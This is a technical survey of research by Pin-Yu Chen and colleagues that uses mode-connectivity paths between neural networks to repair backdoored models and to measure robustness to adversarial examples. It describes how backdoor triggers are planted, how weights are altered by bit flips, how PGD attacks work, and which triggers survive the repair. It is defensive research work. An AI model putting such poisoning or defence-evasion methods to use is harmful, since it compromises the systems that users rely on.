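# Pin-Yu Chen's work on mode connectivity and adversarial robustness

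## Paths between trained networks and the three attacks studied

Mode connectivity means that a simple curve can join two separately trained neural networks through the space of their possible weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and each point on the curve is a working network about as accurate as the two at its ends. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) applied this finding to adversarial robustness, the study of how networks behave when someone tries to make them fail. They reported that networks a short way along such a curve resist backdoors present in the networks at both ends, and that robustness to maliciously altered inputs varies along a curve even where the ordinary loss stays low.

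The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. Pu Zhao and Xue Lin were at Northeastern University in Boston, and Pin-Yu Chen, Payel Das and Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy were at IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York. They did most of the work while Zhao was an intern at IBM. Chen, who received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 2016, specialises in the robustness and safety of neural networks. An undated staff profile, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Pin-Yu Chen*, lists him as a principal research scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center. IBM Research's *Trustworthy AI* page includes a 2026 conference paper of his among the team's publications.

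The paper's practical motivation comes from the reuse of trained networks. Many people lack the time, hardware and data to train a network, so they download one that somebody else has trained and adapt it with a small set of their own examples. The Next Web's *Scientists found a way to plug adversarial backdoors in deep learning models* (2020) compares the risk to that of installing an application into which a hacker has slipped malicious code. The comparison is imperfect because security firms have ways to find malicious code in a program, whereas a network is a mathematical function with millions of parameters that nobody can read line by line.

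In Zhao and colleagues' scenario, a user has downloaded two models of the same architecture, both possibly tampered with, and has a limited amount of bona fide data, meaning clean examples with correct labels. A user with only one model can make a second by fine-tuning the first, or training it a little further, on the clean data. The user does not know whether anyone attacked the models, or how. Chen told the technology publication TechTalks that the method assumes only that the model might have been tampered with, for instance because it performs well but comes from an untrusted source.

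### Loss landscapes and mode connectivity

A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answers are on a set of examples. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps. If a network had only two weights, one could draw the loss as a relief map, with the weights as coordinates and the loss as height. Real networks have millions of weights, too many to draw, but their loss is still a function of all the weights, called the loss landscape. Training starts at a random point in this landscape and moves downhill until it settles at a low point, called a minimum or mode. A second run from another random start settles at a different one.

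Until 2018 researchers usually pictured these low points as the floors of separate valleys, with good reason, because error can rise sharply along a straight line between two trained networks. Halfway along this line, every weight is the average of its values in the two networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, tested such a line between two VGG-16 networks, a plain design of stacked image filters, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In the middle of the line the test error reached 90%, the same as random guessing. Two residual networks, whose design adds shortcuts that skip over layers, did somewhat better, with worst errors of 80% and 66%.

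The same group then allowed the path to bend. Two straight segments joined at one well-chosen point kept the training loss and test error nearly constant along the whole path, and so did a smooth curve with one control point. This held for several families of networks on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100.

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) reached the result independently in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. They used the nudged elastic band, a method from physics and chemistry for finding the easiest path between two states of a molecule. It places a chain of intermediate networks between the two trained ones and moves each one towards lower loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that none slides back towards an end. Where the loss between neighbours is still too high, the algorithm inserts more networks. Training loss along the finished chains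 was essentially the same as at the ends, and test error was slightly higher. Draxler and colleagues conjectured that the low-loss part of weight space is a single connected region. This goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from ten trained networks for each of a range of image classifiers.

The networks along the path differ in behaviour as well as in weights. This matters because if they all computed the same function as the ends, a backdoor at the ends would be in every one of them. Such a path would be easy to construct, since doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next, for example, can leave a network's behaviour unchanged. Garipov and colleagues tested whether the networks differ by combining the predictions of one end of the curve with those of a point further along. Combining networks reduces error only when they make different mistakes, and from t ≈ 0.4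 onwards (t is the position on the curve, running from 0 to 1) the pair did as well as the two independently trained ends combined.

Many paths can connect the same two networks, so a defender who fits a path is choosing one of them. Garipov and colleagues used different random seeds to fit two bent paths between the same pair of VGG-16 networks. The corners of the two paths were 29.6 units apart in weight space, while the endpoints were 50 apart.

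### Fitting a path

Zhao and colleagues took over the fitting procedure of Garipov and colleagues and used the smooth version, a quadratic Bezier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂, for t from 0 to 1.

Here w₁ and w₂ each contain all the weights of one of the two given networks, the endpoint models, and they stay fixed. The bend, θ, is a third set of weights of the same size, and training changes only θ. For any t, the formula gives a complete network in which each weight is a mix of the corresponding weights in w₁, θ and w₂, in proportions that add up to 1. The mix is all w₁ at t = 0 and all w₂ at t = 1. At t = 0.5 it is 0.25 w₁, 0.5 θ and 0.25 w₂. At t = 0.1 it is 0.81 w₁, 0.18 θ and 0.01 w₂, so the network is still mostly the first model.

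The bend θ pulls the curve off the straight line between w₁ and w₂, but the curve does not pass through θ itself, because θ never makes up more than half of the mix. If θ lies exactly midway between w₁ and w₂, the formula reduces to that straight line, (1 − t)w₁ + t w₂, which fails badly, so all of the improvement comes from moving θ away from the midpoint.

The fit aims to make the loss low on average over the whole curve. Written out, it minimises

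L(θ) = E[ l(φ(t)) ], with t drawn uniformly between 0 and 1,

where l is the ordinary loss of one network on the data and E stands for the average over the draws. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a value of t at random between 0 and 1.
2. Build the network φ(t) from w₁, θ and w₂.
3. Compute its loss on a batch of the data.
4. Change θ slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and leave w₁ and w₂ alone.

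The mix multiplies θ by 2t(1 − t), so the same factor scales each update to θ. The factor is 0.5 at t = 0.5 and 0.18 at t = 0.1, and draws near the ends of the curve, where it approaches zero, hardly move the bend. The curve uses the same bend for every value of t, so the fit is a compromise across the whole curve.

Ideally, the loss would be averaged over equal lengths of the curve, which equal steps in t do not cover. But sampling by length would depend on θ and make the gradient intractable, so Garipov and colleagues sampled t uniformly instead. When they measured both averages on their finished curves, the values were very close.

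The procedure amounts to training one more network. Zhao and colleagues ran it for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Afterwards the user can compute the network at any t with simple arithmetic, without further training.

Chen has continued to study the geometry itself. Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, matched up the neurons of two networks before fitting the curve between them. Neurons within a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the network's output, so two networks may look further apart than they are. The plain fit ignores this symmetry. Ren, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Revisiting Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks with Bezier Surface*, extended mode connectivity from curves to surfaces of low loss.

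### How little data a path needs

The 2018 studies fitted their paths with the entire training set. A user who has downloaded a model has far less data, so Zhao and colleagues first had to check that a path between two untampered networks could still be found with much less. They used two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), and two types of network, a 16-layer VGG and a 26-layer ResNet (residual network). The two untampered VGG endpoints for CIFAR-10 had test accuracies of 88% and 86%.

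When Zhao and colleagues fitted the path between the VGG models with 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the networks along it were at most 5 percentage points less accurate than the endpoints. With 1,000 images, the loss was at most 10 points. They measured accuracy on 5,000 images not used in the fit. The least accurate network was usually near t = 0.5, whatever the amount of data, which makes sense because that point is furthest from both endpoints and is where the path bends most.

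This result is encouraging because the bend has as many parameters as a full network, and 1,000 images could not determine them all. The endpoints probably explain much of the result, since they make up half of the mix even in the middle of the path and 82% of it at t = 0.1. A user who stays near one end should therefore lose less accuracy than the worst-case figures suggest.

However, the test was easier than practical use in one respect. Zhao and colleagues took their clean images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, which has the same ten classes and the same origin as the endpoint models' training data. Someone adapting a downloaded model to a new task will often have examples that differ from its original training data.

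### Backdoors, error injection and evasion

The paper deals with three attacks, which strike at different points in the life of a model.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons part of the training data by adding a trigger pattern to some examples and changing their labels. Zhao and colleagues put a small white block in the lower right of 10% of the training images and relabelled those images, either all to one class or each to a class that depended on its original label. The network learns its normal task but also learns to give the attacker's chosen label to images with the trigger. Ordinary testing gives little sign of the attack. In the version with a single target class, the backdoored VGG models misclassified 13% and 15% of clean CIFAR-10 images, against about 12% for untampered models, and a user without an untampered model for comparison would have no reason to notice the difference.

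In error injection, the attacker leaves the training data alone and changes the stored weights of a trained model so that it misclassifies a few chosen inputs. The inputs themselves are unaltered and carry no trigger. On a deployed system, the attacker can flip the bits that hold the weights with a laser or with row hammer, a technique that disturbs neighbouring memory cells. Zhao and colleagues picked 1,000 test images and altered the weights to make the model misclassify 4 of them, while trying to keep its answers on the other 996 unchanged. All 4 were misclassified, but accuracy on other clean images fell from 88% and 86% to 78% and 75% in the two models, a larger side effect than the backdoor had. A victim who knew the original accuracy could tell that something was wrong, but not which inputs the attacker had chosen.

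In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a model in use give a wrong answer by slightly changing its input, without altering the model itself. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too faint for a person to see. The attacker needs no access to the training data and may not need to know the model's weights, because repeated queries can reveal which changes work, and adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. Chen had worked on this kind of attack before. The Next Web mentions AutoZoom, a tool of his that helps developers find such weaknesses in models whose internals they cannot see.

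How a path can be used depends on whether an attack tampers with the model or with its input. A backdoor or an injected error is in the weights, so moving to other weights might remove it. For these two attacks, Zhao and colleagues gave the defender only the small clean data set. Adversarial examples exist even for normally trained networks that nobody has tampered with, so there is no damage to undo. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the path to measure robustness to evasion, fitting it with the entire training set and attacking the networks along it one by one.

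## Repairing tampered models with a trained path

Zhao and colleagues call their repair method path connection. Later papers call it mode connectivity repair, or MCR. It applies the curve-fitting procedure to models that may be tampered with:

1. Take the two suspect models, or one suspect model and its fine-tuned copy, as the endpoints.
2. Fit the bend θ on the bona fide data alone.
3. Choose a value of t, compute the network at that point and use it in place of the originals.

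Chen has nicknamed the method a "model sanitizer". IBM published the code under the name model-sanitization and filed a patent application for the method.

### Choosing a network without seeing the attack

The third step is hard because the user doesn't know the trigger, and so can measure accuracy on clean data but not the attack success rate (for a backdoor, the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label). Networks very close to an endpoint are accurate but nearly identical to a tampered model. Further along the path, the backdoor weakens, but clean accuracy usually falls too.

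Zhao and colleagues therefore use the fall in accuracy to judge whether the network has moved far enough. They recommend picking a network about 6 percentage points less accurate than the endpoint when the user can measure accuracy on a full clean test set. When the user has only the bona fide data, they recommend estimating accuracy by cross-validation, which means splitting the data into five groups, fitting the path on four, and testing on the fifth, with each group serving as the test once. These estimates are noisier, so the recommended drop is 10 points. With only 50 images, the estimates strayed far from those for larger sets, and Zhao and colleagues advise using more.

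They set the 6-point threshold after looking at curves that showed the attack success rate. It therefore suits the attacks they tried, and a backdoor that is harder to remove could remain after a drop of that size. The rule may also be impossible to follow exactly when data are plentiful, since the path between untampered VGG models with 2,500 images never lost more than 5 points. The main results do not test the rule directly, because they are for t = 0.1, 0.2 or 0.7, depending on the network and dataset, and a user following the rule might choose a different t.

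### Results on backdoors

The single-target version of the white-block backdoor succeeded on at least 98% of triggered images in the VGG models for CIFAR-10 and the ResNet models for SVHN. Zhao and colleagues compared path connection with several simpler remedies that use the same clean images. Fine-tuning trains the backdoored model further. Pruning removes the filters that matter least to the output, then retrains the rest. Training from scratch does not use the downloaded models. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

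| Network and number of clean images | Path connection | Fine-tuning | Pruning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 84% / 1.5% | 88% / 43% | 50% / 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, 50 | 63% / 2.5% | 46% / 2.8% | 81% / 82% | 20% / 2.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet, 250 | 89% / 4.3% | 89% / 63% | 91% / 92% | 34% / 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 250 | 77% / 2.3% | 83% / 20% | 79% / 86% | 29% / 8.2% |

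Fine-tuning is the only competitive alternative, and how it compares depends on the network. On the CIFAR-10 VGG models, it removed the backdoor about as well as the path did but lost more accuracy, especially with 50 images. On the SVHN ResNet models with 250 images, it matched the path's accuracy but left attack success at 63%. With 500 or more images, attack success was between 7% and 29%, compared with 2.5% to 3.6% for the path. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet models with 250 images, fine-tuning was 6 points more accurate than the path, but the attack still worked on a fifth of the triggered images. Path connection does not always give the most accurate model, but it removed this backdoor more consistently. Its worst result was on SVHN with a VGG network and 50 images, where the attack still succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 61% after fine-tuning.

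The repaired networks had largely gone back to recognising what was in triggered images. Zhao and colleagues found that, away from the ends of the path, the error rate on these images followed the same trend as the error rate on clean ones. The attack success rate alone could not show this, because it could also be low if the network gave triggered images some other wrong label.

Fine-tuning settings are also hard to choose without knowing the attack success rate. When Zhao and colleagues varied them on the VGG models, a high learning rate (larger steps in training) removed the backdoor quickly but damaged accuracy. A low rate preserved accuracy, but with 1,000 images the attack success rate stayed at about 40%. A user who sees only clean accuracy would prefer the low rate and keep the backdoor. The path was less sensitive to its training settings. In ten fits on ResNet models with different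 starting points and learning rates, the standard deviation of clean accuracy was under 0.4 points with 2,500 images and between 1.4 and 2.9 points with 50.

The repair also worked on CIFAR-100, and in a test where the attacker had poisoned 30% of the training data for one endpoint and 10% for the other. The demonstration with a single tampered model is less convincing. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 images and connected the original to the fine-tuned copy. When they trained the path on 250 images, the trigger stopped working entirely at t = 0.25. But the trigger had no effect on the fine-tuned copy either, and the copy was more accurate than the network at t = 0.25, so in this example the user would have done better to use the copy.

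### Results on injected errors

In the error-injection tests, both endpoints misclassified the same four chosen images, so a difference of 25 percentage points in attack success rate between two methods represents a single image.

At t = 0.1, the path removed all four errors on both datasets, with both types of network and with every amount of clean data from 2,500 images down to 50. On the CIFAR-10 VGG models, the repaired network reached a clean accuracy of 92% with 2,500 images and 88% with 50, compared with 88% and 82% for fine-tuning. The 92% is higher than the accuracy of the same models before the attack (88% and 86%), so the gap between the methods is more informative than the absolute figures.

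Zhao and colleagues write that only path connection and training from scratch removed the errors completely, but in their own results fine-tuning also removed every error from the CIFAR-10 VGG models at every data size. Across all four combinations of network and dataset and five data sizes, fine-tuning left one error in 7 of 20 cases and none in the other 13. Almost any further training on clean data evidently undoes injected errors, so the main benefit of the path here is better clean accuracy.

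### Why the path might remove a backdoor

Surprisingly, a curve between two backdoored models can pass through clean ones. Zhao and colleagues tested whether this happens because any change to the original weights destroys a backdoor. They added random noise to the weights of 1,000 copies of a backdoored model, and the copies had low clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. In the comparison on CIFAR-10 VGG models, noise cut clean accuracy to 21% and left attack success at 97%.

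This rules out large random moves, but the noise moved the weights much farther than the path does by t = 0.1. The noise in each weight had a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two endpoints in that weight, so a noisy copy typically lay as far from the original as the other endpoint did. On a straight line, the step to t = 0.1 would cover a tenth of that distance, and the bend in the path adds some more. Noise of the same length as the actual step would have been a better control.

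Zhao and colleagues also compared input gradients, which describe how a network's loss would change if each pixel of an image changed slightly. Two networks with similar gradients on an image respond to it in similar ways. The gradients of networks on the path were closer to those of the endpoints on clean images than on triggered ones. The path therefore preserves the endpoints' treatment of normal images better than their treatment of the trigger. This does not fully explain why fitting a curve on clean data repairs the model, since training on clean images neither rewards nor penalizes the backdoor.

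Zhao and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew about the defence and prepared for it by training a whole curve of backdoored networks, then releasing only its two ends. The defender fitted a new curve between them, using clean data the attacker could not touch. Most networks between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75 were free of the backdoor, a narrower range than before. At t = 0.27, with 2,500 images, clean accuracy was 90% and attack success was 3.8%. Fine-tuning did nearly as well, at 88% and 4.1%. A similar preparation for error injection also failed.

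### Tests with other triggers

All of these backdoors used one kind of trigger, a small white block. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested the method against six backdoor attacks, including some with harder triggers, on a small residual network. They gave every defence 5% of the clean training data. Path connection, using the network at t = 0.3, reduced the average attack success rate from 99% to 25.59%. It reduced the rate to 4.65% for a simple patch and 1.62% for a pattern of faint waves, but only to 64.33% for a trigger blended into the image, where plain fine-tuning reduced it to 36.60%.

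Li and colleagues suggested that triggers containing complicated noise make it harder to train a good path. Their method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to attend to the same parts of an image as the copy, averaged 7.22%. The amount of clean data mattered a great deal, and with 20% of the training set, both methods stopped nearly all six attacks.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, ran a much larger test and got worse results. They used an 18-layer residual network, again with 5% of the clean training data, and took the network at t = 0.4. On CIFAR-10 they tried twelve attacks, each at three poisoning rates. After path connection, the attack success rate was still above 90% in 15 of the 36 cases and below 15%, their threshold for a successful defence, in only 6. One attack, which faintly blended a Hello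 Kitty picture over 5% of the training images, succeeded 99.61% of the time before the repair and 99.01% after it.

These results are consistent with the original ones, which came from experiments that combined an easy trigger, a high poisoning rate and small images. In a setup almost identical to the original, with a white square in the corner of 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, Peng and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 2.01% after the repair. The rate rose to 7.62% when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images and to 18.06% at 1%. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the rate was above 99% after the repair, even with the white square.

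The failures would also have been hard for a user to notice, because on ImageNet100 the repaired networks were often slightly more accurate on clean images than the backdoored ones. A user who waited for accuracy to drop would have concluded that the network had not moved far, but at t = 0.4 it was already most of the way to the middle of the path.

### When both endpoints lie in one loss basin

Peng and colleagues attribute the failures to where the endpoints lie. A loss basin is a connected region of weight space in which the loss stays low. If both endpoints lie in the same basin and that basin also has a low loss on triggered images, a curve between them can stay inside it and keep the backdoor. For example, when they joined a backdoored model to a slightly fine-tuned copy of itself, the loss on triggered images stayed low along the whole curve.

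The formula for the curve shows what happens in the extreme case. If both endpoints have the same weights w, it becomes

φ(t) = [(1 − t)² + t²] w + 2t(1 − t) θ.

At t = 0.3 this is 0.58 w + 0.42 θ. The curve is now a straight line that runs from w halfway to the bend, which it reaches at t = 0.5, and then back to w. Fitting it amounts to damped fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues start θ at the midpoint of the endpoints, which is now w itself. The loss on clean images is already low there, so little pushes θ away. The factor 2t(1 − t), which is at most a half, scales both the update to θ and the effect of θ on the network, so for the same gradient and learning rate a step moves the network at most a quarter as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. A copy that has changed only slightly is close to this extreme case.

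The diagnosis best fits the single-model version of the repair. It less clearly explains the failures in the tables. Peng and colleagues list the settings for those runs, including the 200 epochs of training and the learning rate, but not which models they used as endpoints. If one endpoint was always a fine-tuned copy of the other, as in their illustration, the tables are little evidence of how the repair would work for a user who has two separately trained models.

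Their remedy uses the symmetry between neurons to move one endpoint to a different basin. Peng and colleagues copy the backdoored model and reorder the copy's neurons to match those of the original as badly as possible, the reverse of the alignment that Tatro, Chen and colleagues used. The copy still has the backdoor, but it now lies far away in weight space. The repair has two stages:

1. Fit a curve between the original and the reordered copy on clean data, and take the network at t = 0.4. The curve has to cross unfamiliar territory, so this network has a high loss on triggered images, but its clean accuracy also suffers.
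2. Reorder the neurons of this network to match the original again, fit a second curve between the two, and take the network at t = 0.4. This recovers much of the clean accuracy while keeping the loss on triggered images high.

One round was not enough, so they ran three, with a little fine-tuning after each. The attack success rate fell below 15% in every test on image classifiers, including those on ImageNet100. On CIFAR-10, with the blended trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, it fell to 10.53%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 90.1%. Accuracy dropped more on ImageNet100, from 84.4% to 76.6% with the same kind of trigger at the lowest poisoning rate.

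Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem showing that badly matched endpoints raise an upper bound on the average loss along the curve. A higher bound does not necessarily mean a higher loss, and the bound also rises for clean images, so the main evidence for the method is experimental. The experiments do not isolate the effect of reordering. Three rounds require fitting six curves for 200 epochs each, while path connection requires only one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

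An earlier test suggests that the repair can fail for reasons other than a shared basin. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor in a program that follows an object through a video, so that it loses the object when a small black-and-white pattern appears. They then trained another backdoored tracker from a different random start, connected the two with a path and took the network at t = 0.5. Precision, which measures how well the tracker locates the centre of the object, hardly changed on untouched videos. On attacked videos it was 25.52% before the repair, 17.27% after a repair with 5% of the clean samples and 22.05% with 10%. An untampered tracker scored 80.89% on the same attacked videos.

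Separate training did not help here, which counts somewhat against the diagnosis of Peng and colleagues. The trackers were built on an existing image-recognition network, and training left some of its layers frozen. If both trackers started from the same network, they shared the weights in those layers and may have ended up close together despite being trained separately. Li, Zhong and colleagues suggested instead that tracking is more complex than classification, and that repairing the response to single frames may not be enough to repair the whole process. A cleaner test would join two independently trained image classifiers that share a blended trigger.

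### Larger models

The limits are clearest in CLIP, a vision-language model that learns to match pictures with captions. Peng and colleagues planted a backdoor in its image encoder and gave the defences about 120,000 captioned photographs. Path connection left attack success above 96% on every task, while the reordering method cut it to between 0.3% and 5.3%. But reordering sometimes reduced accuracy sharply, from 70% to 42% when CLIP classified CIFAR-10 images without further training. Other defences for language and vision-language models in 2025 and 2026 don't train a curve. Some average the suspect model's weights with those of related models, which dilutes a backdoor that the others lack. Others estimate the direction in which the backdoor shifted the weights and subtract it.

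## Robustness to adversarial examples along a path

To study evasion attacks, Zhao and colleagues used the full CIFAR-10 training set to fit paths between three pairs of VGG models: two regular models, a regular model and an adversarially trained one, and two adversarially trained models. Adversarial training attacks the model at every step and updates its weights on the altered images with their correct labels. This makes the model more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean images.

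Zhao and colleagues fitted all three paths with the standard loss. Only clean images therefore shaped the bend, even between two adversarially trained models.

### The robustness barrier

The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses a network's own gradients to find a harmful change to an image:

1. Compute how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
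3. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, bring it back to that limit.
4. Repeat from the new image.

Zhao and colleagues used ten attack steps and set ε to 8/255, so no pixel could change by more than 8 of the 256 brightness levels. They attacked nine networks on each path, at t = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, using the whole test set. A network's robustness loss is its loss on the resulting images, measured against the correct labels.

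A barrier is a stretch of a path where the loss rises well above its value at both ends. None of the three paths had a barrier in standard loss, but all three had one in robustness loss, and it was more pronounced on the two paths with at least one adversarially trained endpoint. Networks on the path between two adversarially trained models were less robust than either endpoint but had similar standard loss, so a user who checked only clean accuracy would miss the difference. On CIFAR-100, Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for two regular models and for a mixed pair. They did not test two adversarially trained models because adversarial training worked less well on that dataset.

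The barrier between two adversarially trained models is unsurprising. The bend makes up half of the mix at t = 0.5, and it was trained in the ordinary way on clean images, which does not normally produce a robust network.

Zhao and colleagues saw the mixed pair's barrier as geometric evidence for the "no free lunch" hypothesis, which holds that gaining robustness always means giving something up. But a barrier on one path does not show that every path has one. For example, the straight line between two regular networks has a large barrier in ordinary loss, but a curve between the same networks avoids it. Similarly, a path fitted without regard to robustness is weak evidence about what a search for robust paths might find.

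The barrier is also hard to define for the mixed pair. *BUMP* (2026), a paper on straight-line paths between networks, uses the standard definition, which is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two ends. This definition assumes that the ends have similar losses. A regular model has a much higher robustness loss than an adversarially trained one, so no path between them can have a low robustness loss throughout. If the loss fell steadily from 4 to 1 along a path, the formula would give a barrier of 1.5, even though the loss never rose. Only a rise above the regular model's loss would give new information about the landscape, and even that would not show that robustness requires a trade-off.

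### Curvature and robustness loss

To try to explain the barrier, Zhao and colleagues examined the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to an image's pixels, with the weights held fixed. It describes how the slope of the loss changes as the image changes. Its largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature in the direction in which the loss bends upwards most sharply. Zhao and colleagues estimated λmax by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector converges to that direction. This avoids writing out the whole matrix, which has 3,072 rows and columns for a CIFAR-10 image.

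Along all three paths, λmax rose and fell with the robustness loss (the loss on adversarial examples), and the two were highly correlated. The correlation also held on the CIFAR-100 paths. λmax did not necessarily follow the error rate on either clean or adversarial images.

Their Proposition 1 is meant to explain the correlation. It starts by approximating the loss near an image x. For a small change δ to the image,

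l(x + δ) ≈ l(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and H is the input Hessian. The second term is the change that the slope alone predicts, and the third corrects for curvature. The argument then has four steps:

1. An attacker who may make a change of length ε does best, to a first approximation, by moving along the gradient. Writing u for the gradient scaled to length 1, the change is δ = εu.
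2. Substituting this into the approximation gives a robustness loss of l(x) + ε‖g‖ + (ε²/2) uᵀHu, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient.
3. Now compare two networks on the path. By assumption, the standard loss l(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. A lemma states that ‖g‖ is also the same, so the second term cancels too. Only the difference in curvature remains.
4. If the gradient points in the direction of sharpest curvature, uᵀHu equals λmax. The difference in robustness loss is then ε²/2 times the difference in λmax.

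The lemma is the weak step. Its proof starts from the equality of the losses along the path and differentiates it with respect to the input, which is valid only if the equality holds for every input in a neighbourhood of x. In that case, the losses at any two points on the path are the same function near x, so their Hessians are equal as well as their gradients. λmax would then be constant along the path, so the approximation would give a constant robustness loss and there would be no barrier.

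The alternative is that the losses are equal only at the data points themselves. This allows the Hessians to differ, but it also allows the gradients to differ, and the first-order term no longer cancels. Take an input that is a single number, with a data point at x = 0, and two networks with these losses near it:

- Network A: 0.5 + x + 5x²
- Network B: 0.5 + 4x + 5x²

Networks A and B both have a loss of 0.5 at the data point and a second derivative of 10. If the attacker can move x by up to ε = 0.03, close to 8/255, the loss rises to 0.5345 for A and 0.6245 for B. Network B is less robust although its curvature is the same. For a change in curvature alone to raise A's loss to 0.6245, A's second derivative would have to increase from 10 to 210, because the curvature term contains ε², which is only 0.0009 here.

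Even the assumption of equal losses at the data points is doubtful. The proof needs the loss on each image to stay constant along a path, but only the average loss over many images stays nearly constant. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of networks on a path and found that the networks make different mistakes, so the loss on individual images must change.

The proof therefore does not explain the observed correlation. Gradient size and curvature may rise together in less robust networks, in which case λmax would follow the robustness loss without being its main cause. Measuring ‖g‖ at the same nine points would be a simple way to check this.

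### Training the path for robustness

In a follow-up experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the path itself on adversarial examples, a procedure they called robust connection. The fitting procedure was otherwise the same: at each step they attacked the sampled network with PGD and updated the bend to lower the loss on the altered images. The bend therefore minimises

E[ max l(φ(t), x + δ) ],

where the maximum is over the changes δ that the attacker may make, and the average is over t and the training images.

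The barrier disappeared between two adversarially trained models and between two regular ones, but remained between a regular and an adversarially trained model. At least for the adversarially trained pair, the original barrier came from the way the path was fitted. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a regular and a robust model are always separated by a barrier, whichever loss trains the path. Two ways of fitting the same kind of curve are limited evidence for such a general claim, and path-finding methods can miss paths that exist. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods do not reliably connect separately trained networks even in ordinary loss, and that its own algorithm does so more consistently.

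Zhao and colleagues also tested whether averaging the outputs of many networks from one path would defend against adversarial examples. They drew the networks at random from the path between two regular models. Adversarial examples made for one of the endpoints succeeded 85% of the time before averaging and 79% after. They got a similar result with a path trained on adversarial examples. They attribute the small gain to adversarial examples transferring between similar networks. The test favoured the defender because the attacker knew nothing about the path or its networks, and an attacker who did could have attacked the averaged output directly.

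In 2020 Chen told TechTalks that work was under way on attacks at the inference phase, when a model is in use. That year Tatro, Chen and their colleagues also returned to the barrier between robust models. They suspected that much of it came from the arbitrary order of neurons within each layer, and tested this with their neuron matching.

To match the neurons, they ran a sample of training images through both networks and recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each image. In every layer, they computed the correlation between each neuron of one network and each neuron of the other. A standard assignment algorithm then found the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, and they reordered the second network's neurons to follow it.

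Tatro and colleagues then trained curves on adversarial examples between pairs of robust CIFAR-100 models, with and without matching. Without matching, they found barriers in both clean and robust accuracy. Matching removed or greatly reduced the barrier in clean accuracy and considerably lowered the one in robust accuracy. For ResNet32, a small residual network, the midpoint of the matched curve had 5.3% higher clean accuracy and 1.3% higher robust accuracy than the endpoints. For GoogLeNet, a much wider network, adversarial training of the curve overfitted, so they stopped it after about 20 epochs, and only the matched curve avoided a barrier.

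These results conflict with the follow-up by Zhao and colleagues, which found no barrier between two robust models on a path trained on adversarial examples, even without matching. Tatro and colleagues say the barrier they found without matching confirms the earlier one, but that one was on a path trained with standard loss. The different networks and data may account for the conflict. In ordinary loss, matching helped narrow networks most. On CIFAR-10, it raised the lowest accuracy along the curve from 82.8% to 87.8% for the smallest network and from 92.1% to 93.1% for GoogLeNet. However, GoogLeNet had a barrier in robust accuracy, so width alone does not remove the problem.

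Both papers nevertheless suggest that a path of robust networks can exist between two robust models. Neither found such a path from a regular model to a robust one, though Tatro and colleagues did not test that pair.

### Several kinds of perturbation

All the attacks so far limited the largest change to any one pixel (ℓ∞). Attacks can also limit the sum of the changes (ℓ1) or their Euclidean length (ℓ2), and training against one kind of attack only partly protects a model from the others. In *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Li and Liu (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 model that classified 49% of images correctly under the ℓ∞ attacks it was trained against, but only 30% under ℓ2 attacks. They looked for models that were robust to more kinds of attack on paths between models trained against different kinds. Wang, Li and Liu wrote the first version of the paper, from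 March 2023, and Chen joined them in a later one.

They first connected an ℓ∞-trained model and an ℓ2-trained model with an ordinary path, trained on clean images. The networks along it had poor robustness to both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. Zhao and colleagues had found much the same barrier between robust models, but this experiment used a 110-layer residual network.

Wang and colleagues then trained the bend on adversarial examples of both kinds. At each step of the attack, they computed one candidate change per kind and kept whichever raised the loss more. This procedure, multi steepest descent (MSD), had already been used to train single models. The best network on the path was 48.19% accurate under the attack that lowered its accuracy most, compared with 45.92% for a single model trained with MSD.

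For three kinds of attack, they repeated the search in stages. They trained three models, connected them in two pairs, and picked a good network from each path. They then trained both networks further and connected them. A variant that takes less compute starts from one ℓ∞-trained model and trains it for five more epochs to make each of the other endpoints. The table lists accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack and the share of images that withstood all three.

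| Method | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD, single model | 40.14% | 48.58% | 47.50% | 38.35% |
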